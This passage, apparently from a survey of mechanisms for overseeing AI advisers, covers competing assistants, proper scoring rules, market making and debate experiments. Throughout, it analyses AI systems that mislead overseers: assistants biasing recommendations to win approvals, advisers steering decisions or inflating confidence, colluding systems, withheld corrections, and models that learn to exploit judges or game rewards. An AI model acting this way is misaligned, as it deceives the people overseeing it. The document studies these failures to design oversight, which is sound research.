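| What the user does | What else the theorem assumes | Her payoff in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the systems and responds optimally to their rules | An aligned system could lead her to her exact best action | At least the benchmark minus $2\varepsilon$ |
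| Honestly reports what she expects from each action in every round, then usually picks the better ones | Honest conversation would teach her roughly what each action is worth | Close to what she would get with everyone's information, minus $2\varepsilon$ and further error terms |
| Evaluates each system, then uses only the best | Nothing more | At least the benchmark minus $2\varepsilon$ |

The theorem about honest conversation is meant for less calculating users, but its guarantees are very weak for conversations of realistic length. It models the user's choice with the same kind of noisy rule as in RLHF, where $\lambda$ measures how consistent her choices are. To meet the theorem's assumption, Collina and colleagues suppose that her information and the systems' are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth less to someone who has the other. One error term is $\ln|\mathcal A|/\lambda$,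 where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, so it is small only when $\lambda$ is large. But another term grows exponentially in $\lambda$ unless the conversation is very long. With two actions and $\lambda=10$, the first term is about 0.07. Getting the other down to about 0.1, with a 1% chance that the conversation fails to converge, would take more than $10^{24}$ rounds by the paper's formula. Real conversations may converge much faster than this worst case.

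The theorem about picking the best system is more practical. The user would pick a system that offered the ideal rule, so in equilibrium the others can't leave her much worse off than that rule would. The theorem assumes that developers care about what she does even when she uses a rival's system. She also has to measure how well each system serves her, which requires cases where she eventually finds out what the right action was.

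### Testing the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model does. For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, they used a language model prompted to answer like an ordinary person in place of the human. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, they used people's average ratings. In each case they created 100 advisers by giving one model 100 rewordings of a prompt. The best combination of the advisers with nonnegative weights had a squared error about 52% lower than the best individual adviser's on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. A plain average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best individual adviser. Advisers with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or an action-film fan, gave similar results.

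They also compared nine language models with individual respondents in American opinion polls. The best combination of models consistently came closer to a respondent's answers than the best single model did, and adding models generally reduced the error.

These results support the idea that a mixture is an easier target than a single aligned model. They don't establish the condition in the theorems, which limits the largest error over all actions and states, because the experiments measured average squared error. A mixture could fit most moral scenarios well and still be badly wrong about a rare one that matters. The ETHICS "human" was also a language model, with a prompt much like its advisers'.

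In a separate simulation, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for small markets of up to six systems, in which the user picks the best one. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and usually exceeded it. In most of the markets, she did significantly better with two systems than with one. The three payoff tables were small and two were invented, so the simulation is mainly a check of the mathematics.

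### Whether the user knows the rules

The models of persuasion and competition both assume that the user knows each system's reporting rule and draws the right conclusions from its reports. On average, such a user is never worse off for listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the cause.

The one-patch example shows how a mistake about the rule can reduce the overseer's accuracy. Suppose she believes that the assistant recommends three sevenths of flawed patches, but it actually recommends six sevenths. If she follows its advice, she is right only 40% of the time, compared with 70% if she ignores it. She could notice the mistake without knowing any right answers, because the assistant would recommend 90% of patches instead of the 60% she expects. But an assistant that recommended a random 60% of patches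 would pass that check, and following its advice would make her right only 46% of the time. To detect that, she needs to check some of the recommended patches to see whether they were sound.

Users learn a model's rule mostly from their own and other people's experience, and an update can change the rule. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that correct beliefs and equilibrium play are demanding assumptions, since the equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. They also expect commitment to become a worse description of AI agents that adapt over time, and cheap talk may be a better model for those agents.

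The developers also need to know that they are competing. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a defense attorney whose payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney identifies half of the guilty defendants as guilty and describes everyone else as innocent, which is just enough to get them acquitted. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, the same as with no advice, while full information would give her 2. Consulting two biased advisers is therefore not enough, because at least one of them has to respond to what the other conceals.

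### Collusion and shared aims

In a Nash equilibrium, no system can gain by changing its strategy alone, but systems may still gain by agreeing to change together. In the doctor's case, the companies would have no reason to agree to hide information, even if they could pay each other, because their total payoff is highest when the doctor is fully informed. This result depends on the two companies' payoffs having equal weight in the doctor's. Suppose instead that the user's payoff is 0.9 times system 1's plus 0.1 times system 2's, and that hiding a fact lowers system 1's payoff by 0.05 and raises system 2's by 0.2. The user's payoff falls by 0.025, but the systems' combined payoff rises by 0.15. System 2's developer could pay system 1's developer to have system 1 withhold the fact, and both developers would gain.

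Shared aims are probably a greater danger than secret agreements, since they need no coordination. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and every company's model gives an extra 0.2 to any prescription. Averaging cancels the models' competing preferences between drugs but leaves their shared preference for prescribing, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the doctor can lose up to 0.2 under the guarantee. If five coding assistants are all rewarded only for approvals, their biases don't cancel at all. One can use the 60% rule while the others stay silent, and none can get more approvals by changing its own rule, so the overseer is still right only 70% of the time.

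Collina and colleagues also consider systems whose developers all try to match the user's payoff but make random errors. If the errors are independent and average to zero, an unweighted average of the systems' payoffs gets close to hers once there are enough systems. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 systems to be 95% sure of $\varepsilon\le0.1$. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but there are only a handful of leading developers, and they train on much of the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

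The model also assumes that every system has the same evidence. If instead only company A's system knows about a side effect of drug A, company B's system can't reveal it, even if it would gain by doing so. Rivalry is therefore most useful for uncovering facts that at least one system knows and has a motive to reveal.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users with different aims and finds that competition forces systems to reveal full information when they can tailor what they tell each user.

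Rival advisers can sometimes help without any commitment from the overseer. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) shows that with more than one adviser, the prospects for getting them to reveal everything they know depend on whether the unknown state has one dimension or several. To see why having several dimensions can help, suppose an overseer has to decide how much time to spend on a patch's speed and how much on its security. One assistant is biased only about speed and another only about security. If she asks each about the topic it isn't biased about, and uses its answer for nothing else, both do best by telling the truth. To do this, she has to know which assistant is biased about which topic.

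## Paying an adviser for information

A biased adviser misleads the overseer because it cares about what she does. If she controls its reward, as developers do when they train an AI system, she can reward it for accuracy. She then doesn't have to hope that its own aims lead it to disclose something useful, as she does with a committed sender. How well this works depends mainly on whether she ever finds out the truth.

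### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an AI adviser reports a probability $r$ that a patch is sound, and the overseer later learns whether it was. A *scoring rule* turns the report and the outcome into a reward. The rule is *proper* if the adviser maximizes its expected reward by reporting its real belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected reward. Paying $5 whatever happens is proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it gives the adviser no reason to be accurate.

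The best-known strictly proper rule is squared error, also called the *Brier score*. The assistant loses $(1-r)^2$ if the patch is sound and $r^2$ if it is flawed. If it believes 0.9, its expected losses from reporting 0.9 and 0.7 are

$$0.9(0.1)^2+0.1(0.9)^2=0.09,\qquad 0.9(0.3)^2+0.1(0.7)^2=0.13.$$

If the assistant believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $r$, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$. The first term is uncertainty that the assistant can't remove, and the second is the loss added by misreporting, so the assistant does best by reporting $r=p$. Absolute error can reward misreporting. At a belief of 0.9, the expected absolute error is $0.9(1-r)+0.1r$, which is lowest at $r=1$, so the assistant would claim to be certain.

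In this favorable case, an honest report gives the overseer all of the assistant's information about whether the patch is sound, even if she can see very little for herself, because the best decision depends on the assistant's signal only through the posterior.

Proper rules also never pay less for better information. A scoring rule is a decision problem in which the actions are reports. The expected score from an honest report is therefore a convex function of the posterior, like $h(p)$ in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, and garbling the adviser's signal can never raise the expected score. In the original patch example, the expected loss is 0.25 without a signal, 0.21 with the overseer's 70% signal and 0.09 with the model's 90% signal. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) adds that every convex function is the expected score of some proper rule, and that such rules can represent every decision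 problem, so one signal ranks above another in the Blackwell order exactly when it earns at least as much under every proper rule.

This holds on average, not for every observation. A test result that lowers an adviser's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 raises its expected loss from 0.09 to 0.25. But before the adviser runs the test, it can't expect the result to increase its loss.

All of this assumes an adviser that maximizes its expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies advisers that dislike risk, for whom the usual rules can fail to make honest reporting the best choice. For example, an adviser might be paid 1 minus the squared error and value each payment at its square root. If it believes an event has a probability of 0.9, it does best by reporting about 0.83, because the lower report raises its payment if the event doesn't happen.

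### When the forecast decides what happens

Scoring becomes harder when the overseer acts on the forecast and sees only the result of what she did. Suppose two patches fix the same bug, and she installs whichever one the assistant rates higher. The assistant believes that patch A is sound with probability 0.5 and patch B with probability 0.25. If it reports both probabilities honestly, she installs A, and its expected loss is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B, she installs B, and its expected loss is $0.25\times0.75\approx0.19$. The assistant gains by steering her to the worse patch because B's outcome is easier to predict.

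*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives a version of this example from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Several remedies exist, and each requires dropping part of that setup.

One remedy is for the overseer to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues prove that she must take every action with some probability to create strict incentives for honesty about all of them. Suppose she installs the higher-rated patch 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a matching payment rule that divides each score by the probability of the action she took. Errors about the lower-rated patch then count 20 times as much when she installs it, which makes up for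 how rarely that happens. The assistant's expected loss is the sum of its losses on both patches, whichever she favors, so it gains nothing by steering her. The drawback is that she sometimes has to install a patch she thinks is worse. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to doing that when an action is bad enough.

Another remedy is to give the adviser a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the adviser recommend an action, which the overseer always follows, and ask which payments make both the recommendation and the forecast honest. They show that such payments amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the overseer's project. For a patch that either works ($c=1$) or doesn't ($c=0$), one such payment is

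$$2qc-q^2,$$

where $q$ is the adviser's stated probability that the patch works. The adviser in effect buys $2q$ shares that each pay 1 if the patch works, for a total price of $q^2$. If its belief is $p$, it does best by stating $q=p$, and it then expects to earn $p^2$. Recommending A is worth 0.25 and recommending B only about 0.06, so it recommends A.

This requires the overseer to measure how good the result is for her, which may be the hardest part. It also limits what she can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that she can strictly elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. If she also paid for accuracy about a particular side effect, the adviser would again have a reason to recommend actions with predictable results.

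Some language models are already trained with this payment as their reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a model 1 for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. Since $c$ is 0 or 1, this reward, $c-(q-c)^2$, equals $2qc-q^2$, with the model's answer in place of the recommended patch. They warn that some other proper rules don't work here. With a logarithmic score, a model gets 0 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence. If it gives an answer with an even chance of being correct and honestly states a confidence of 0.5, it averages $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$.

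Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions that require several steps. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after training on correctness alone, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On other datasets the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so honesty about confidence carried over only in part. An overseer would need that honesty to carry over to questions that nobody can grade. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of such rewards and finds that models can game the rewards through the confidence they state.

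Hudson's own remedy uses two or more predictors and gives each one its score minus the average score of the others. The overseer takes the most favorable forecast for each patch and installs the patch that looks best. Suppose A's true chance is 0.5, and one predictor reports 0.2 while the other reports 0.5. She still installs A, and the first predictor's expected loss is 0.34, which is 0.09 more than the other's 0.25. If both understate A, she installs B, but neither gains, because B is easier to forecast and this improves both predictors' scores equally. The basic proof assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, Hudson found that training on the competitive score made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

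The adviser may also want approval for its own sake, like the assistants in the persuasion examples. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that earns a proper score for its report and also a prize if the report gets the agent's action approved. It shows that, when perfect screening is possible, the overseer's best approval rule always gives the agent a reason to misreport.

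She can allow for this exaggeration by raising the bar for approval. In the original patch example, she loses 4 if she approves a flawed patch, so she wants to approve only patches that are at least 80% likely to be sound. Suppose approval is worth as much to the assistant as 0.01 of squared error. It will then exaggerate by up to 0.1, since $0.1^2=0.01$. If she approves every report of at least 0.8, patches with only a 70% chance of being sound get through. If she raises the bar to 0.9, the assistant is willing to report 0.9 only when it believes the chance is at least 0.8. She then approves exactly the right patches, even though many of the reports are inflated.

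To find this bar, she has to know how much the assistant values approval. If approval is worth more than 0.04, no bar works, because an assistant that thinks a patch has less than a 0.8 chance of being sound would be willing to claim certainty. The assistant's score in this model also doesn't depend on whether she approves the patch, so she has to find out whether rejected patches were sound.

### Half the truth

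When the overseer never learns the outcome, she can compare several advisers' reports, as in *peer prediction*, or pay for information according to how much it seems to help her.

Even when sellers are honest, a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it she no longer needs to pay. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) proposes having a language model inspect the information for her, decide whether to buy it based on its content, and forget it if the answer is no.

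Inspection doesn't reveal what the seller left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows this with a small example, restated here in terms of patches. A patch has a 10% chance of containing a vulnerability. The seller knows that a security scanner has flagged it, which raises the probability to 40%. The seller also knows that this scanner gives many false alarms on this kind of code, which lowers it to 20%.

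The buyer uses the logarithmic score, and pays for the improvement she expects once she has seen the information. If her estimate moves from 0.1 to 0.4, the improvement appears to be

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx0.31.$$

With both facts, the buyer's estimate moves only to 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.04, so the seller earns about seven times as much by hiding the correction. The buyer would have been better off with no information, because given everything the seller knows, an estimate of 0.4 scores 0.05 worse on average than her original 0.1.

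The example depends on the buyer not drawing conclusions from the seller's silence. If the scanner were reliable, the probability would be 50% and the seller would earn more by saying so. If the buyer knew that the seller had checked the scanner, she could therefore infer from the seller's silence that the scanner was unreliable. But when the seller is an AI system that knows far more than she does, she often won't know which facts it could have mentioned.

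### Buying information about information

A natural remedy is to let somebody else sell the correction. Before buying the scanner's warning, the buyer can buy information about whether to buy it, then information about that information, and so on.

In the simplest version of this, the buyer uses each round of purchases only for the decision just before it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why this can fail, using the example of a choice among raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the best meal, rice is somewhat unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. The first round offers the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. The second offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. The buyer can use the fact about boiling when she decides which first-round facts to buy, but she no longer has it when she chooses the meal. The best she can do is buy only the warning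 about legumes and eat rice.

Their *recursive inspection protocol* keeps everything the buyer has paid for:

1. The buyer posts a decision, and sellers offer information at a price.
2. A language model inspects the offers on her behalf. It posts its own decision, about which offers to buy, and sellers respond with information about that.
3. This continues to a fixed depth.
4. The purchases then run in reverse, starting with the deepest round. Each one can use the offers made up to that point and everything bought in deeper rounds.
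5. The buyer makes the original decision with all the purchased information and forgets the rest.

In the legume example, she now picks the meal while still knowing about boiling. In the scanner example, a second seller can offer the fact about false alarms while her agent is considering the warning.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that this protocol's expected payoff, calculated before the buyer knows what the offers will be, is at least as high as that of any other protocol that follows the same rules. The rules forbid her from using an offer made for a decision unless she buys it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that she makes the best possible purchases, since in hindsight she would always prefer to have made the same decision without paying for the information that led her to it. It compares ways of responding to the same offers, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the correction.

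### Rewarding changes of mind

Generating new information takes substantial resources for an AI system, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different mechanism for training. It builds on *AI safety via market making* (2020) by Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher. In Hubinger's proposal, one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, and a second model looks for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The two models take turns until the prediction stops changing. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the second model.

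The predictor works like the price in a market. If it predicts 0.7 and some argument would permanently lower the person's estimate to 0.3, the opponent can profit from that argument, so the predictor learns to predict 0.3 from the start. A stable prediction should therefore account for every argument the opponent could make.

Hubinger stresses that the opponent must care only about its next step. An opponent that also cared about later steps could release information in small pieces to collect more reward. In the patch example, if its reward were the distance it moved the estimate, it would receive $0.3+0.2$ for revealing the scanner's warning first and the correction later, but only 0.1 for revealing both at once. Hubinger also accepts that people may find a false argument more convincing than a true one, in which case the market settles on the wrong answer.

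Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making by prompting the same language model to play both roles. For Qwen models, the final answer was more accurate than the first by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the dataset. GPT and Llama models gained less and lost slightly on one dataset. Two of the five GPT models became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Since both roles had the same knowledge and Gho and colleagues assumed good faith, the trial provides little evidence about an overseer facing a better-informed system. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a more direct test that measures how much more reward an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

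Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. Several copies of a model, all with the same knowledge, take turns adding information until none of them expects to gain by adding more. The overseer records what she would have decided after each addition. At the end, she uses everything she has heard to judge how much each addition improved her decision, and subtracts its cost. Copy $n$ receives

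$$R^n=\mathbb{E}\big[U(a_n)-U(a_{n-1})\mid\text{all the information}\big]-\text{cost}_n,$$

where $a_n$ is her decision after the $n$th addition and $U$ is her payoff.

In the scanner example, with costs of zero, the rewards are:

| What the first copy reveals | What the second copy reveals | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | The correction | −0.05 | 0.09 |
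| Both facts | Nothing | 0.04 | 0 |

Hiding the correction is no longer profitable, because the second copy earns 0.09 by supplying it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. Of all the information that meets this condition, the first copy chooses whatever appears most valuable to the overseer.

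The copies could still earn more in total by agreeing to hide the correction, since the warning alone appears to be worth 0.31. The number of copies therefore must not be fixed in advance, so that another copy can always break the agreement. That safeguard is weak if the copies act to increase their joint reward, as copies of one model might.

The mechanism can also fail to reveal the information that is best given everything the system knows, which is what an ideal overseer would want. Suppose the overseer would reject a patch, but an easily checked fact shows that she should approve it. A second easily checked fact seems to refute the first, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. Approving the patch is worth 1 more than rejecting it, but the third fact imposes a burden of 100 on the same scale, perhaps because it would take her weeks to check. It would be best to reveal the first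 fact alone. The first copy won't reveal it, because another copy would refute it with the second fact, and the burden of defending it with the third would outweigh the benefit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this shortfall and hope to show that the overseer's loss can never exceed some measure of the burden of defending the correct information, but they have not proved such a bound.

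## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In market making, a second copy of the model can earn a reward by supplying a fact the first copy left out. *Debate* uses a similar incentive. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each has a reason to expose what the other hides or gets wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. Debate relies on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

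To test debate, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge who knows less than the debaters. The simplest way to get both is to ask questions about a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The judge sees only what the debaters choose to pass on from the text. Comparing the judge's accuracy with that of someone who has read the text shows how much of the missing information the debate conveys.

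### Human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories were about 28,000 characters long. Since they are invented, general knowledge doesn't help, and in 91% of debates the judge gave each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55% at the start.

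In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment or ask questions, and decided when to end the debate. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round.

The comparison was *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends one answer. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge doesn't know whether it is correct. A consultant had twice as much space per round as a debater.

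The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, were right 84% of the time when judging debates and 74% when judging consultancies. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge who answered "50–50" at the start and stopped would score −1, which is better than the average for consultancies.

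In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence. In 46% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had overlooked evidence or used it badly. More skilled experts should therefore make debates more reliable and consultancies less reliable. The results with GPT-4 as the expert give this some support, as judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was worse than human consultants at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when humans did. However, Michael and colleagues added the consultancies and the AI debaters months after the debates began, so the participants and their experience differed between conditions.

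### AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program checked every quotation against the story.

| Experts | Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate | After reading the story |
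|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate recovered about 60% of the performance gap for the AI judge, by the measure used for weak-to-strong training. Human judges came close to the accuracy of people who had read the story. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Letting them question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

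Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This matters for training, because developers who can't check answers can still train a system to persuade a judge. But the models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

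### Does debate help when nothing is hidden?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In three, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

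Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant was wrong half the time by design. Debate reliably beat the judge answering alone only on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge. Even on those tasks, the weakest judge gained nothing from debate, and all the judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they judged a debate. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, one of the two mid-strength judges gained slightly from debate, and the other showed no significant gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone.

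Blackwell's theorem helps explain the split, although Kenton and colleagues don't use it. A debate about a hidden article gives the judge new information. In a logic puzzle, a perfect reasoner could work out the answer from the puzzle alone, so a debate can only help a judge who reasons imperfectly. Such a judge may not follow the debate either. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Recursive debate protocols are designed to avoid this by narrowing a dispute to a step the judge can check.

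They also let the expert pick which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. Judges mostly believed a consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second debater opposed the choice, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On the tasks with hidden articles, the expert chose correctly 88% of the time, so trusting the consultant gave higher overall accuracy than debate. In training, accepting wrong answers may matter more than average accuracy, because it teaches the expert to repeat them.

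### Evidence that nobody can fake

The experiments with hidden texts depend heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Without verification, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge couldn't tell. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the debaters finding the right passages for the judge.

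A quotation also differs from the messages in models of persuasion and cheap talk, because a debater can leave it out but can't forge it. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that this difference can have large consequences. His *unravelling* argument applies to a patch as follows.

Suppose an assistant runs four tests on a patch. Each number of passes from 0 to 4 is equally likely, and the assistant's goal is to make the overseer's estimate of that number as high as possible. It can show her the signed test report or withhold it.

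1. If she took silence to mean nothing, she would estimate 2 passes. An assistant with 3 or 4 passes would therefore show the report.
2. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2 passes, for an average of 1, so an assistant with 2 passes would show the report too.
3. Silence would then mean 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, so an assistant with 1 pass would also show it.
4. Only an assistant with no passes is left, and silence gives it away.

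Although the assistant only wants to look good, the overseer learns everything because its report comes with proof. Without proof, she would learn nothing from the report, since the assistant could claim whatever made it look good.

The argument fails if the overseer isn't sure that the assistant has a report. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it never ran the tests, and it can't prove that it didn't. Assistants with 0 or 1 passes now stay silent, and her estimate after silence is

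$$\frac{0.5\times2+0.1\times0+0.1\times1}{0.5+0.1+0.1}\approx1.57.$$

An assistant with 2 or more passes still does better by showing the report, but the failing patches are hidden among the untested ones. The buyer in the scanner example had the same problem, because she didn't know whether the seller had more facts to mention.

When a consultant offers no quotation on some point, a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell whether the story contains nothing relevant or the consultant is hiding something, so the consultant's claims carry little weight without proof. In a debate, the opponent has reason to quote any passage that contradicts a claim, so the opponent's silence is some evidence for the claim. Michael and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason why consultants quoted more per round than pairs of debaters did.

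### Finding out who has more evidence

Unravelling doesn't help much if both sides have more good evidence than the judge has time to read. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study this problem with the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage rises have coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 200 historical periods in different countries, 40 include a rise in the minimum wage. The politician knows that 32 of the 40 support one side and 8 support the other, but not which is which. Two economists know all the cases, and each argues for one side. The politician has time to check only four cases from each.

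Both economists can find four genuine cases, so the politician learns nothing from verifying those eight cases alone. But the politician can announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their name. If each case has a 10% chance of qualifying, an economist with 32 cases has a 97% chance of having at least one that qualifies, compared with 57% for an economist with 8. Name length has nothing to do with wages, but the preference makes the cases each economist presents depend on how many they had to choose from, which the politician can't observe directly.

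Heckett and Conitzer extend this idea to sets of four cases. An economist can form 35,960 such sets from 32 cases but only 70 from 8. The best arbitrary rule depends on whether the economists know each other's evidence.

**If they don't**, the politician can put all possible sets in a random order, separately for each side, and favor whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist does best by submitting their highest-ranked set, whatever the other does. The economist with less evidence wins only if one of that side's 70 sets ranks highest of all, which has probability

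$$\frac{70}{35{,}960+70}\approx0.19\%.$$

**If they do**, the politician can do better by highlighting about 0.45% of the sets at random. A highlighted set beats one that isn't, and a separate coin toss for each pair of highlighted sets decides in advance which one wins. The economist with more evidence has about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the other usually has none. Suppose the weaker side has three. Each of the 162 beats all three with probability 1/8, so the chance that none of them does is less than one in a billion. To pick a set that beats all three, the stronger side needs to know which highlighted sets the opponent has. Heckett and Conitzer show that the politician's overall chance of choosing the wrong side is at most 0.0035%.

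The results also differ in how quickly the error falls. Let $r$ be the number of options open to the side that should win, divided by the number open to the other side. With random ranking, the error is $1/(1+r)$, or about 9% when $r=10$ and 1% when $r=100$. Heckett and Conitzer construct a case with private evidence where no rule gets the error below $1/(2r)$, so no rule can do much better than random ranking in general. When the evidence is common knowledge, the error can fall faster than $1/r^k$ for any $k$. Two debaters who have read the same story are close to this case.

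The full table of winners for the minimum-wage example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns, although a pseudorandom function could probably replace it. Finding the best rule for an arbitrary debate is also hard, because even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems efficiently in all cases.

A more serious limitation is that these rules measure only how much evidence each side has. The amount of evidence is a good guide to the truth about minimum wages if every case counts equally, but it is a poor guide when a single piece of evidence settles the question. For example, one sentence on the last page of a story may reveal the murderer, or a patch may pass 32 tests and fail the one that matters.

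### Debate as a source of rewards

To train a system on a judge's verdicts, developers need a judge that can recognize wrong answers even when nothing is hidden from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in grids. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then read the debate and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

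The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
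| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution is worse than withholding a reward from a correct one.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to recognize wrong solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and judges checked solutions much less often after a critic had spoken, instead summarizing the critic's disagreement as testimony. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative, and both conditions could reflect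 how capable the models are. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the labels but didn't train on them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, the models exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. The other raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

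### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike judges of an invented story, who start out neutral, overseers of a real system often already have a view. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim.

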